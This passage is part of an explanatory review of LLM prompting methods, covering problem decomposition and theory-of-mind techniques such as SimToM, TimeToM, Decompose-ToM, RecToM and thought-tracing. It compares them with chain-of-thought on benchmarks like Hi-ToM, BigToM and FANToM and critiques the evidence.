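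Splitting problems did not always help, and the tree scored 3 to 4 points below CoT on Boolean expressions, multi-step arithmetic and object counting. Zebaze and colleagues attribute this to inconsistency, meaning that a model can fail on a problem very similar to one it can solve.

*Tree of Problems* doesn't test multi-hop questions, which fit its method poorly. The method splits a problem into smaller versions of itself, but finding the actor who played a hitman is not a smaller version of finding that actor's role in *Star Wars*, and the second hop can't start until the first is complete. The paper's variant for such sequential tasks has one branch per level, which makes it a chain. This variant helped the model track a coin through a series of flips. With eight people who might each flip the coin, accuracy rose from 84.0% to 99.8%, but with 16 it rose only from 71.8% to 75.6%.

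### Asking sub-questions only when unsure

*The Art of SOCRATIC QUESTIONING* (Qi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that builds the tree as the model works. The model first tries to answer the question and rates its confidence as high, medium or low. Unless its confidence is high, it writes sub-questions and handles each in the same way, so a sub-question can have sub-questions of its own. It then rewrites the answers as statements, called hints, adds them to the prompt, and tries the original question again. Limits on depth and on the number of attempts ensure that the process ends.

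Like Self-Ask, this method has the model ask and answer its own questions, but one question can lead to several sub-questions, and the model can skip them when its confidence is high. Its tree-structured decomposition tolerates errors better than the one by Zebaze and colleagues, because the model can ignore a hint that seems wrong or irrelevant.

With ChatGPT, the results on two familiar datasets were:

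| | GSM8K | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|
| CoT | 79.0% | 59.7% |
| Self-consistency, 20 chains | 86.0% | 63.0% |
| Socratic Questioning | 89.3% | 65.3% |

On Qi and colleagues' four main benchmarks, in mathematics, physics, chemistry and logic, Socratic Questioning scored about 4.5 points higher on average than self-consistency. It also used fewer calls because it could stop early on easy questions, averaging 9 per question when allowed two attempts and 19 when allowed three, compared with 20 for self-consistency and 31 for ToT. This comparison is better evidence than one with a single chain, although Qi and colleagues counted calls and running time, not tokens.

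Qi and colleagues' comparison with ToT is unreliable because they used an unofficial implementation. The developers of the official code warn on the PyPI page for *tree of thoughts llm* that this implementation cannot reproduce the published results. In the comparison, ToT averaged 29.5%, well below the 45.0% for direct answers, and got none of the mathematics problems right.

The method's weak point is the confidence rating. ChatGPT was often overconfident, so it asked sub-questions less often than it should have. Too little confidence in a correct answer could also lead it to a wrong one. One question was whether sound travels slightly faster on a cold or a hot day. The model correctly chose the hot day on its second attempt, but with only medium confidence. On a third attempt, it collected more hints about humidity and density and changed its answer to "none of these".

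### Trees combined with retrieval

Several methods for multi-hop questions combine document retrieval with a tree of sub-questions. In *Probabilistic Tree-of-thought Reasoning for Answering Knowledge-intensive Complex Questions* (2023), the model writes out the whole tree, and the program scores each split of a question by the average log-probability of its words. This avoids asking the model how confident it is, but a split can be probable as text and still be wrong for the question. In *Reasoning in Trees* (2026), the system can recover from a bad split. If the retrieved text doesn't lead to a satisfactory answer, it rephrases the question and decomposes it again, which adds alternative splits to the tree.

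*Chain or tree?* (Tang and Wu, 2025) addresses a different weakness of ToT, that its branches often repeat each other. Their method shows the model part of the previous branch and tells it to try a completely different strategy. It then merges the branches into a summary, instead of choosing among them, and checks them against retrieved facts. They report better results than earlier methods on question answering, in 14.4% of the baseline's reasoning time. But the method changes the branching, merging and retrieval together, so a higher score doesn't show that more varied branches help. If most errors on these questions come from misreading the documents, as in the failures that Kang and colleagues examined, the fact-checking could account for much of the gain.

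## Nested beliefs: chain-of-thought against perspective-taking prompts

A belief question names the people involved, but the model has to work out from the story what each of them saw. Several prompting methods make this a separate step. They often beat CoT on questions about beliefs about beliefs, though not with every model or on every benchmark.

### One story, three answers

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *TimeToM*, use a story in the style of the Sally-Anne test:

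| Time | What happens | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | John, Bob and Alice are in a room | All three |
| 2 | The celery is in the basket | All three |
| 3 | Alice leaves | All three |
| 4 | The celery moves to the box | John and Bob |
| 5 | Bob leaves | John and Bob |
| 6 | Alice comes back | John and Alice |
| 7 | The celery moves to the table | John and Alice |

The first-order questions are easy. Alice will look on the table, where she last saw the celery, and Bob will look in the box.

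An example of a second-order question is where Bob thinks Alice will look. Bob saw her leave while the celery was still in the basket, and he doesn't know that she came back, so the answer is the basket, even though neither of them would look there. To answer correctly, a model has to track what Bob saw, including what he saw Alice see.

The number of nested beliefs grows quickly with the level of nesting. Five people have 5 first-order beliefs about where an object is, 20 second-order beliefs and 120 fourth-order beliefs, if nobody appears twice in the same belief. Each question is about only one of these, and the model has to identify which.

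### Hi-ToM, BigToM and FANToM

*HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of nested beliefs up to the fourth order. Five characters enter a room, and each in turn may move an object before leaving. A story has one to three of these rounds and averages 26 lines. Each story comes with five questions, ranging from where the object really is (order zero) to where one character thinks a second thinks a third thinks a fourth thinks it is (order four). Each question has 15 answer choices, so guessing would score about 6.7%, according to *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026).

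In half of the stories, characters also make false claims after leaving the room. Listeners believe a speaker who left later than them, because that speaker might have newer information. In one story, Charlotte leaves early, Aiden leaves later, and Isabella leaves last after moving a pear to a red chest. Aiden then tells everyone the pear is in a blue drawer. Charlotte believes him, but Isabella doesn't. Since everyone knows the order in which people left, Isabella thinks that Charlotte thinks the pear is in the drawer. Nobody could infer this from common sense alone, so the prompt for every question lists the rules.

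In 2023, GPT-4 scored 58.1% on Hi-ToM with direct answers and 59.9% with CoT. He and colleagues conclude that CoT does not significantly improve performance, but their sample CoT prompt has the model answer first and then explain. Wei and colleagues had already found that a chain of thought placed after the answer does no better than direct answering, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of CoT.

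Their analysis of GPT-4's mistakes is more useful. The model often answered a simpler question than the one in the prompt. Its second-order answer matched its first-order answer for the same story 72.4% of the time, whereas the correct answers to the two questions matched only 30.9% of the time.

*Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, 2023) introduces BigToM, a benchmark with only first-order questions but more natural stories, which GPT-4 wrote from templates. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor has a true belief in the version where she sees the swap and a false belief in the version where she doesn't. The model chooses between two answers. Other versions ask it to predict what the character will do or to infer a belief from an action.

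*FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) uses 256 conversations that people leave and rejoin. In one, the others discuss Linda's golden retriever while Kailey is getting coffee. A model asked what breed Kailey thinks the dog is should answer that she doesn't know. Further questions about who knows the breed test whether the model's answers are consistent.

### Hiding what a character didn't see

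*Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents SimToM, which uses two prompts. The first has the model list the events in the story that a character knows about. The second gives the model only those events and the question. If Bob didn't see the celery's last move, that move is no longer in the text when the model answers for him, so the model can't mistake the real location for Bob's belief.

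Wilf and colleagues tested SimToM, a perspective-taking prompt, on ToMi, an older collection of Sally-Anne stories with first- and second-order questions and two answer choices. On the false-belief questions, GPT-4 scored 74.25% with CoT and 87.75% with SimToM, while GPT-3.5 scored 34.0% and 81.0%. Tree-of-Thoughts with GPT-3.5 scored only 25.75%, although it used the voting procedure from the creative writing task.

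Using two prompts isn't enough by itself. GPT-3.5 scored 31.75% when the first prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning instead of a filtered story. The filtering is also the hard part. When people filtered the stories by hand, GPT-3.5 answered 96% of the false-belief questions correctly on both ToMi and BigToM.

The filter can also lower accuracy. *UniToMBench* (Thiyagarajan, Parimi and colleagues, 2025) compared SimToM with plain multiple-choice prompts on a wider set of psychological tests. All five models did worse on false beliefs with SimToM, with GPT-4o falling from 89.5% to 79.5%. But GPT-4o rose from 76.7% to 83.5% on understanding hints and from 68.6% to 81.6% on the Strange Stories test. The study had no separate CoT baseline, so it doesn't show whether CoT would have done better.

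### From one belief to the next

SimToM filters the story only once, so to answer a question about where Bob thinks Alice will look, the model still has to use Bob's version of the story to work out what Alice saw. Three later methods handle this second step explicitly.

TimeToM numbers the sentences and has the model write a timeline of what each character witnessed. It answers first-order questions from a shortened timeline that keeps only the facts about objects. For higher-order questions, it finds the times that both characters witnessed. Bob witnessed times 1–5 and Alice witnessed times 1–3 and 6–7, so they share times 1–3. The question then becomes where Alice would look if the story had ended at time 3, and the answer is the basket. The model receives this reasoning as feedback on its first answer and answers again.

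On ToMi's second-order questions, GPT-4 scored 62.25% with CoT, 75.75% with SimToM and 94.5% with TimeToM. Much of TimeToM's gain comes from its shared-times step, which raised GPT-4's score on such questions from 79% to 95% in a separate analysis by Hou and colleagues.

Shared times are the same for "Bob thinks Alice thinks" as for "Alice thinks Bob thinks". This works when people learn things only by watching together, but less well for lies, which the speaker and the listener understand differently.

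Decompose-ToM, by Sarangi, Elgarf and Salam (2025), in *Decompose-ToM*, keeps the order. It removes one character from the question at a time:

1. The model names the first character in the question, here Bob, and rewrites the question as if asking Bob directly: "Where will Alice look for the celery?"
2. It goes through the story sentence by sentence and decides whether Bob knows each one, while keeping a list of who is in which room.
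3. The sentences Bob knows become the new story.
4. The model repeats this for Alice, starting from Bob's story. The question is now simply where the celery is, and the model answers it from what remains.

The percentages of Hi-ToM questions that GPT-4o answered correctly were:

| Method | 1st order | 2nd order | 3rd order | 4th order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60.0 | 40.8 | 22.5 | 21.7 |
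| CoT | 74.2 | 53.3 | 45.0 | 42.5 |
| SimToM | 75.0 | 55.0 | 48.3 | 43.3 |
| Decompose-ToM | 76.7 | 86.7 | 87.5 | 83.3 |

With the reasoning before the answer, CoT nearly doubled GPT-4o's fourth-order score. SimToM added almost nothing to that, while Decompose-ToM nearly doubled it again.

Gemini 1.5 Flash, a weaker model, gained much less, scoring 51.3% on fourth-order questions with Decompose-ToM and 46.7% with SimToM. Sarangi and colleagues attribute this to snowballing errors, since a sentence the model wrongly drops for one character is also missing for every later character. If each decision is right 99% of the time, a single pass over 26 sentences has only a 77% chance of being error-free, although many errors won't affect the answer. Deciding about one sentence at a time also takes a lot of computation.

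### A view inside a view

*Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents RecToM, which also works through the characters in order but keeps a description of the world at each moment instead of a list of sentences.

1. The model turns each sentence into facts, such as "the celery is in the box". A program adds new facts to a running description and deletes those that no longer hold.
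2. The model marks which moments and events the first character could observe.
3. For moments the character missed, the program carries forward that character's last description. If the character hears about a change, the description changes too. The result is the character's view of the whole story.
4. The next character's view comes from this view, not from the original story.
5. The model answers a plain question of fact from the final moment of the last view.

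At the end, Bob believes the celery is in the box and Alice is outside. He also believes she last saw it in the basket, so he thinks she believes it is still there.

Lei and colleagues prove that views built this way satisfy KD45, a standard logic of belief. In particular, a character never believes both a statement and its negation, and applying the procedure a second time for the same character changes nothing. If the model wrongly marks an event as observed, the character's view will still be consistent, but it will be wrong.

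They tested four methods on 400 Hi-ToM questions, 80 for each order. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of the models. Both models got every order-zero question right with every method, so the table omits that order, but the overall score includes it.

| Model and method | Overall | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, CoT | 77.75 | 88.75 | 60.00 | 68.75 | 71.25 |
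| GPT-5.4, SimToM | 89.75 | 92.50 | 88.75 | 87.50 | 80.00 |
| GPT-5.4, TimeToM | 90.25 | 92.50 | 90.00 | 87.50 | 81.25 |
| GPT-5.4, RecToM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, CoT | 92.25 | 100 | 92.50 | 85.00 | 83.75 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, SimToM | 91.25 | 91.25 | 90.00 | 88.75 | 86.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, TimeToM | 87.75 | 78.75 | 86.25 | 86.25 | 87.50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, RecToM | 98.50 | 100 | 97.50 | 97.50 | 97.50 |

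With GPT-5.4, all three structured methods beat CoT by at least 12 points. With Gemini 3 Flash, CoT beat SimToM by 4 questions out of 400 and TimeToM by 18. The open model Qwen3.5-27B scored 90.5% with CoT, 90.75% with SimToM and 85.25% with TimeToM. Perspective-taking prompts therefore don't reliably help current models. Only RecToM beat CoT with all four models. Qwen3.5 scored 100% with RecToM, and the smaller Gemma 4 scored 99.5%, up from 76% with CoT.

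Much of TimeToM's shortfall against CoT came from first-order questions. Gemini answered all 80 correctly with CoT but missed 17 with TimeToM, and Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 also did far worse with TimeToM. This may be because the shortened timeline leaves out something the answer depends on, such as a claim by another character.

### BigToM and FANToM scores

Lei and colleagues also ran the methods on 400 BigToM questions and 324 FANToM questions:

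| Benchmark and model | CoT | SimToM | TimeToM | RecToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigToM, GPT-5.4 | 99.00 | 99.00 | 97.75 | 99.50 |
| BigToM, Gemini 3 Flash | 98.75 | 98.00 | 92.50 | 99.00 |
| BigToM, Qwen3.5 | 96.25 | 94.75 | 91.00 | 98.50 |
| BigToM, Gemma 4 | 93.25 | 88.00 | 80.00 | 99.00 |
| FANToM, GPT-5.4 | 87.96 | 93.21 | 92.28 | 97.53 |
| FANToM, Gemini 3 Flash | 83.02 | 85.49 | 82.10 | 91.36 |
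| FANToM, Qwen3.5 | 81.48 | 86.11 | 86.11 | 89.81 |
| FANToM, Gemma 4 | 68.83 | 75.31 | 77.78 | 86.11 |

On BigToM, CoT matched or beat SimToM and TimeToM with every model. This is unsurprising, since the stories often state whether the character noticed the change, so filtering the story to the character's perspective helps little.

The losses were mostly on true-belief questions. Gemma 4 got 78.5% of these right with SimToM, compared with 88.0% with CoT. On false-belief questions, it got 97.5% right with SimToM and 98.5% with CoT. If a filter removes too much, a character can seem unaware of something they saw.

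SimToM beat CoT on FANToM by 2 to 6 points with all four models, and RecToM beat CoT by 8 to 17. FANToM dialogues are long, and the model has to use remarks such as "I'm back" to infer who heard what.

These scores cover only belief questions, which are easier to score well on than the full benchmark. In the earlier tests by Hou and colleagues, GPT-4 with TimeToM answered 93.0% of the FANToM belief questions correctly, but it answered all five types of question about the same piece of information correctly in only 41.7% of cases. With CoT, the figures were 75.1% and 10.4%.

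### What the extra tokens buy

On Hi-ToM with GPT-5.4, CoT used about 600 tokens per question, SimToM 2,300, TimeToM 3,000 and RecToM 6,600. For each additional thousand tokens, SimToM gained about 7 points over CoT, while RecToM gained a little under 4. With Gemini, RecToM scored 6 points higher than CoT but used 9,400 tokens, compared with 1,100 for CoT.

With GPT-5.4, one RecToM answer costs as much as 11 chains of thought, but Lei and colleagues didn't compare RecToM with a majority vote over 11 chains. Voting may not have helped much, because it corrects random errors better than systematic ones. Wilf and colleagues tested this kind of voting, called self-consistency, with GPT-3.5 on ToMi's false-belief questions. It scored 33.5%, about the same as a single chain.

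A longer single chain might be a stronger competitor. The Hi-ToM prompts of He and colleagues averaged 453 tokens. If the 600 tokens for GPT-5.4 include a prompt of similar length, the model wrote about 150 tokens of reasoning, which isn't much for a fourth-order question about a 26-line story. Gemini used nearly twice as many tokens with CoT and scored 14.5 points higher, but it is a different model with a higher default reasoning effort.

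Two ablations show that RecToM depends more on its descriptions than on having the program update them. When the model updated the descriptions instead, Gemma 4's score on Hi-ToM fell by 1.5 points and GPT-5.4's did not change. When a list of the events each character had observed replaced the descriptions, with each view still built from the previous one, GPT-5.4 fell from 100% to 93% and Gemma 4 from 99.5% to 88.25%.

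That version is close to Decompose-ToM, and with GPT-5.4 it was only about 3 points better than SimToM or TimeToM. With Gemini it scored 94.25%, 2 points above CoT. Nesting the views therefore seems to add little for these models without an explicit record of where everything is, which saves the model from reconstructing the state of the room from a list of events.

### The rules of who sees what

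RecToM's prompts include rules about what people can observe. The rules for Hi-ToM are that someone in a room sees its contents, only the speaker and listener hear a private remark, everyone hears a public claim, and everyone knows when anyone enters or leaves a room. Part of the gain could therefore come from being given these rules rather than from a better way of reasoning.

The last Hi-ToM rule would change the answer to the celery story from the basket to the box. Under ordinary assumptions, Bob doesn't know that Alice came back, and he thinks she will look in the basket. Under that rule, he would know that she had returned. Because he believes the celery is still in the box, he would expect her to see it there.

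An experiment on SimToM gives some idea of how much such rules can contribute. SimToM's prompt for ToMi also explains who knows what, and Wilf and colleagues added the same rules to a CoT prompt for GPT-3.5:

| Method | False belief | True belief | Memory and reality | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoT | 34.0 | 77.5 | 97.5 | 64.1 |
| CoT with the rules | 78.75 | 48.0 | 79.5 | 66.6 |
| SimToM | 81.0 | 51.0 | 100 | 72.8 |

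The rules alone produced 45 of SimToM's 47 points of improvement on false beliefs. They also lowered the score on true beliefs by almost 30 points, so they mostly made the model more likely to conclude that a character didn't know something. Wilf and colleagues conclude that the rules don't inflate SimToM's advantage, which is fair for the overall score, which the rules raised by only 2.5 points, but not for the false-belief score. SimToM still leads CoT with the rules, but about two-thirds of that lead comes from questions about where the object is now or was at the start, which don't concern anyone's beliefs.

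RecToM scored at least 98% on both true and false beliefs in BigToM with every model, so it didn't improve on one by losing accuracy on the other. The Hi-ToM benchmark supplies a list of rules with each question, including in its CoT prompts. If Lei and colleagues kept that list in their baselines, CoT had much of the same information as RecToM, and RecToM's advantage was that it applied the rules to one event at a time. They print the prompts for RecToM but not for the baselines, so it is uncertain how much RecToM benefited from information the baselines lacked.

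Hi-ToM uses a script to generate each story and work out the correct answers by tracking every character's beliefs according to fixed rules. RecToM comes close to rebuilding that script, with the language model translating sentences into facts. A score of 100% shows that the model translates these simple sentences very reliably. It is weaker evidence about situations where nobody has written down who can observe what, and Lei and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended settings would need more work.

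RecToM still makes errors about what characters see and hear. In one BigToM story, a branch snaps off a tree and the text states that Leonardo doesn't notice, but the model marked the event as one he observed. In FANToM, the model sometimes treated a person who arrived near the end of a conversation as having heard all of it.

Explicit structure doesn't guarantee good results either. SymbolicToM, an earlier method that keeps a graph of each character's beliefs, scored 69.75% on Hi-ToM with GPT-5.4, 8 points below CoT. Lei and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to how SymbolicToM handles what characters tell each other.

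### How this differs from Self-Ask

Decompose-ToM is the closest of these methods to Self-Ask. Both replace a hard question with a series of easier ones, and in both, each answer determines what the next question refers to. But belief questions have to be broken down from the outside in, whereas multi-hop questions are broken down from the inside out. To find the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", the model starts with the innermost part, the performer, but to find where Bob thinks Alice will look, it has to start with Bob. If a Self-Ask prompt kept the multi-hop order, the model might first ask where Alice will look. The correct answer is the table, which doesn't help answer the original question.

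The intermediate answers also differ. In a multi-hop question, a name is enough to connect one hop to the next. In a nested-belief question, the intermediate answer has to include everything Bob knows, and leaving out what he doesn't know is just as important. Self-Ask never removes anything from the prompt, so the full story would still be there when the model answered the last follow-up question.

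One of SimToM's ablations suggests that this could be a serious handicap. Wilf and colleagues had GPT-3.5 list what the character knew and then answer the question, all in a single prompt. It scored 58.75% on ToMi's false-belief questions, compared with 81.0% when it answered in a separate prompt that included only the part of the story the character knew. With the single prompt, the model often answered according to the real state of the world. Newer models may be better at ignoring what a character didn't see.

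The experiments that introduced SimToM, TimeToM, Decompose-ToM and RecToM don't include Self-Ask as a baseline. A test on Hi-ToM could give Self-Ask the benchmark's rules and examples that start with the outermost character, then compare it with Decompose-ToM. Since both would ask much the same questions, the difference in accuracy would show how much it helps to remove the parts of the story a character doesn't know about.

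## Search over several hypotheses on social tasks

What someone believes or wants is often open to several readings, so considering several alternatives might help answer social questions. Very few experiments have tested this. Two studies compare ToT and CoT scores on belief questions, and a third tried both methods in games but tabulates scores only for CoT. Thought-tracing and DEL-ToM, two methods from 2025, adapt search to mental states.

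### ToT and CoT on belief questions

Wilf and colleagues ran ToT with GPT-3.5 on BigToM as well as ToMi. Each benchmark had 400 false-belief and 400 true-belief questions, and guessing would score 50%. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Method | BigToM, false | BigToM, true | ToMi, false | ToMi, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoT | 56.25 | 95.5 | 34.0 | 77.5 |
| Self-consistency | 54.75 | 96.5 | 33.5 | 80.5 |
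| ToT | 15.75 | 92.0 | 25.75 | 80.0 |

On BigToM's false-belief questions, ToT usually chose the wrong answer and did far worse than guessing. It scored 23.0% on questions about what a character believes and 8.5% on what the character will do, compared with 71.5% and 41.0% for CoT. On ToMi, ToT did worse than CoT only on second-order questions, scoring 18.5% against 36.5%. The two were about equal on first-order false-belief questions.

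Wilf and colleagues suggest that the voting procedure, borrowed from the creative writing task, may explain the weak performance of Tree-of-Thoughts. A Tree-of-Thoughts prompt written for belief questions might do better.

The other, more recent comparison is in *Active Confusion Expression in Large Language Models* (Du, Hou and colleagues, 2025), which tested a reasoning model, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. On three sets of belief stories, ToMi, Hi-ToM and ExploreToM, ToT scored less than one point higher than CoT and used more tokens. The reported scores are consistent with about 300 questions per benchmark, so a one-point lead would be about three questions.

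This model improved more when a program interrupted its chain of thought at words such as "tricky" or "confused" and inserted a summary of where the people and objects were. Its Hi-ToM score rose from 69.3% to 76.7%, and token use fell by a third. A better record of the story seems to have been more useful to the model than extra branches.

Other social tasks have received even less attention. There appears to be no published comparison of ToT and CoT on recognising emotions or on Social IQa, a benchmark of three-choice questions about everyday situations. *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (2022) uses 1,954 of these questions, which ask about things like a person's intent or needs, or how others will react. *Is Sarcasm Detection A Step-by-Step Reasoning Process in Large Language Models?* (2024) argues that methods such as CoT and ToT are a poor fit for detecting sarcasm because people don't judge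 it by step-by-step logic.

### Negotiation and strategic games

*GTBench* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests language models on ten games. Four are board or counting games with no hidden information, such as Tic-Tac-Toe and Nim. The others include games where a player has to consider what the opponent knows or intends, such as negotiation, a blind auction, a simple form of poker and the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

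In their version of ToT, the model wrote three candidate thoughts and voted on them, then did the same with three candidate moves. Each pairing played 50 valid matches, with each side moving first in half of them. The score is the model's points minus its opponent's, divided by their combined points, so 0 means they scored equally and −1 means the model scored no points.

*GTBench* provides little support for the claim that ToT harms weaker models, though it is sometimes cited as evidence for it. Duan and colleagues report that CoT and ToT "do not always help", and that against an opponent making random moves, the more elaborate prompts made most models worse. The table that separates strong from weak models covers only CoT. Against GPT-3.5, CoT lowered CodeLlama-34B's average score from −0.01 to −0.09, left GPT-4's at 0.13 and raised Llama 3 70B's from 0.04 to 0.07. These scores are averages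 over all the games, so they don't show the results for negotiation or poker.

GPT-4's errors suggest one reason why voting on moves might not help. Duan and colleagues examined 157 turns that GPT-4 played with CoT and found that a third of the errors were failures to notice that a move would immediately win the game or prevent a loss. A model that misses this when choosing a move may also miss it when voting.

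### How thought-tracing works

*Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) introduces thought-tracing, a method that follows one person through a text and keeps four hypotheses about that person's thoughts. Its structure is based on sequential Monte Carlo, a statistical method for tracking something hidden that changes over time.

1. **Prepare the text.** The program splits the text into things the person does or says and descriptions of everything else. The model then infers what the person perceived at each point.
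2. **Start.** The model writes four hypotheses about the person's thoughts, each with a weight of ¼.
3. **Carry forward.** At the next point in the text, the model updates each hypothesis in light of what the person has now perceived.
4. **Weigh.** If the person acts, the model judges how likely that action would be under each hypothesis. It picks one of six options, from "very likely (around 90%)" to "very unlikely (below 10%)". The program turns these into numbers and scales them to add up to 1.
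5. **Resample.** If a few hypotheses have most of the weight, the program draws four new ones from the existing set in proportion to their weights. Strong hypotheses may appear twice and weak ones may disappear. If the wording becomes too similar, the model paraphrases them.
6. **Summarise.** The model merges the hypotheses at each point into one description, giving more room to those with more weight.

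Suppose a man opens a cabinet, sees a plate and moves on to the fridge. If he wanted the plate, he probably would have taken it, so that hypothesis should get a low weight. If the four hypotheses have likelihoods of 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, normalizing them gives weights of 0.56, 0.31, 0.06 and 0.06.

To decide when to resample, the program calculates the effective sample size, which is normally 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is about 2.4, which is above the threshold of 2, so the program keeps all four hypotheses. With likelihoods of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the effective sample size would be about 1.7, and the program would resample.

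Thought-tracing's evaluator rates how well a hypothesis explains what the person did, whereas ToT's rates how promising a partial solution looks. Thought-tracing never backtracks, and it combines its branches instead of choosing one. It is not given the benchmark question during tracing. The model that answers the question receives the original text and the finished trace.

### Thought-tracing's scores

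Kim and colleagues tested four ordinary models and several reasoning models on four benchmarks. Paraphrased ToMi rewords the ToMi stories to make the actions less obvious. The FANToM score counts a conversation only if the model answers every question about it correctly. In MMToM-QA, a person searches a home for an object, and the questions ask what the person believes or is looking for. The table shows percentages for some of the models:

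| Model and method | Paraphrased ToMi | BigToM | FANToM | MMToM-QA, beliefs | MMToM-QA, goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct | 59.5 | 98.0 | 11.1 | 74.5 | 39.8 |
| GPT-4o, CoT | 67.0 | 98.0 | 40.7 | 82.3 | 56.1 |
| GPT-4o, thought-tracing | 76.0 | 98.8 | 41.5 | 78.4 | 37.8 |
| GPT-4o, thought-tracing and CoT | 74.3 | 99.2 | 54.7 | 93.1 | 42.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, direct | 57.3 | 96.4 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 42.9 |
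| Llama 3.3 70B, CoT | 64.5 | 92.4 | 11.3 | 49.0 | 44.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, thought-tracing | 71.3 | 99.2 | 9.4 | 59.8 | 27.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.3 | 96.8 | 37.9 | 73.5 | 24.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 64.0 | 97.2 | 1.9 | 97.1 | 44.9 |

Thought-tracing beat CoT on Paraphrased ToMi by 6.5 to 16 points across the four ordinary models. On FANToM, the trace alone did about as well as CoT for three of the four models, but all four did better when they also reasoned step by step from the trace.

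Thought-tracing's results on MMToM-QA are worse than Kim and colleagues suggest. They write that it improved every model on every benchmark, but Llama's average on MMToM-QA fell from 47.0% to 44.0%. They also report an average of 56.0% for GPT-4o with CoT, but its scores for beliefs and goals imply about 69%. That would put CoT ahead of thought-tracing (60.0%) and level with the combination of the two (69.0%).

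GPT-4o with thought-tracing beat DeepSeek-R1 on all four benchmarks. OpenAI's o1 came closer, scoring 73.0% on Paraphrased ToMi at its high effort setting. That is 3 points behind GPT-4o with thought-tracing, a difference that could be chance with 600 questions. On MMToM-QA, o1 scored 76.5%, higher than any model with thought-tracing. Kim and colleagues note that GPT-4o's traces were much shorter than most of the reasoning models' chains. If they measured only the finished traces, the comparison leaves out the hypotheses and ratings written along the way.

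*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that early evidence doesn't support using CoT for theory of mind. On Paraphrased ToMi, CoT raised GPT-4o's score on false beliefs from 38.5% to 76.0% but lowered its score on true beliefs from 80.5% to 58.0%. Thought-tracing beat CoT on both, with 84.5% on false beliefs and 67.5% on true beliefs, but its true-belief score was still below the original 80.5%.

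### Which part of thought-tracing helps

Kim and colleagues removed parts of the method to see how much each contributed. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points:

| Model and benchmark | Without inferring perceptions | With equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Paraphrased ToMi | −16.2 | −4.2 |
| Llama 3.3, Paraphrased ToMi | −12.8 | −1.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, Paraphrased ToMi | −19.5 | −4.3 |
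| GPT-4o, MMToM-QA | −7.0 | −4.0 |
| Llama 3.3, MMToM-QA | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, MMToM-QA | −2.0 | −9.0 |

On Paraphrased ToMi, working out what the person perceived accounted for nearly all of the gain over direct answers. That step resembles the filtering in SimToM and needs no search. Weighing the hypotheses mattered more on MMToM-QA for two of the three models, probably because someone searching a home keeps doing things that count for or against a hypothesis.

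Neither change shows what keeping four hypotheses adds, since the version with equal weights still keeps four. A version with one hypothesis would show this. Kim and colleagues also didn't compare thought-tracing with ToT or with a vote among several chains.

### Belief updates and a trained verifier

*DEL-ToM* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses dynamic epistemic logic, a formal system for describing how beliefs change. The logic represents a situation as a set of possible worlds and records which worlds each character considers possible. A character believes a statement if it is true in every world that character considers possible.

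Events work the same way. If Mary moves chocolate from a drawer to a table after John has left, the actual event is the move, but the only event John considers possible is that nothing happened. The logic pairs each world w with each event e that could happen in it. A character a in the pair (w, e) considers another pair (v, f) possible under this condition:

(w, e) → (v, f) for a, if w → v for a and e → f for a

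John considered only worlds with the chocolate in the drawer, and in his view nothing happened, so he still believes it is there.

The language model goes through the story line by line and states the belief in question after each line, without having to write any logic. A 16-line story therefore produces 16 statements, each of which is right or wrong. One example asks where Owen thinks Liam thinks Chloe thinks some celery is. Chloe puts it in a green bucket and leaves, and Liam then moves it to a red bathtub. The answer stays "green bucket" because Chloe didn't see Liam move the celery.

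To train a verifier, Wu and colleagues generated 20,000 examples with the Hi-ToM script. A program based on the logic calculated the correct belief after every line, and GPT-4o-mini wrote traces with both right and wrong steps. Llama 3.1 8B then learned to predict whether each step was correct.

When answering a new question, a small model writes up to 1,024 traces and the verifier scores every step. The program adds up the scores of the traces that give the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total. These are the percentages of correct answers on Hi-ToM:

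| Model | All orders, one trace | All orders, with verifier | 4th order, one trace | 4th order, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 44.3 | 60.0 | 34.0 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55.5 | 64.5 | 47.8 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.1 | 84.5 | 46.0 | 65.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.4 | 81.0 | 36.8 | 75.0 |

Accuracy rose with the number of traces when the verifier was used, but not with a majority vote among the same traces. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the dynamic, social nature of the task. A simpler explanation is that the model's errors are systematic, which voting can't correct.

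Results also depend on how the program combines step scores. Taking the lowest score or the product of all the scores worked reliably, while taking the average or the last score sometimes made results worse as traces were added. One wrong belief can ruin the answer but barely lower the average. If 15 steps score 0.95 and one scores 0.1, the average is still 0.90, while the lowest score is 0.1.

Wu and colleagues also tried a beam search, which is close to ToT's breadth-first search, with the verifier as the evaluator. Qwen3-4B scored 85.0% this way, about the same as the 84.5% from choosing among finished traces. Ziru Chen and colleagues had similarly found that tree search rarely beat re-ranking for SQL queries.

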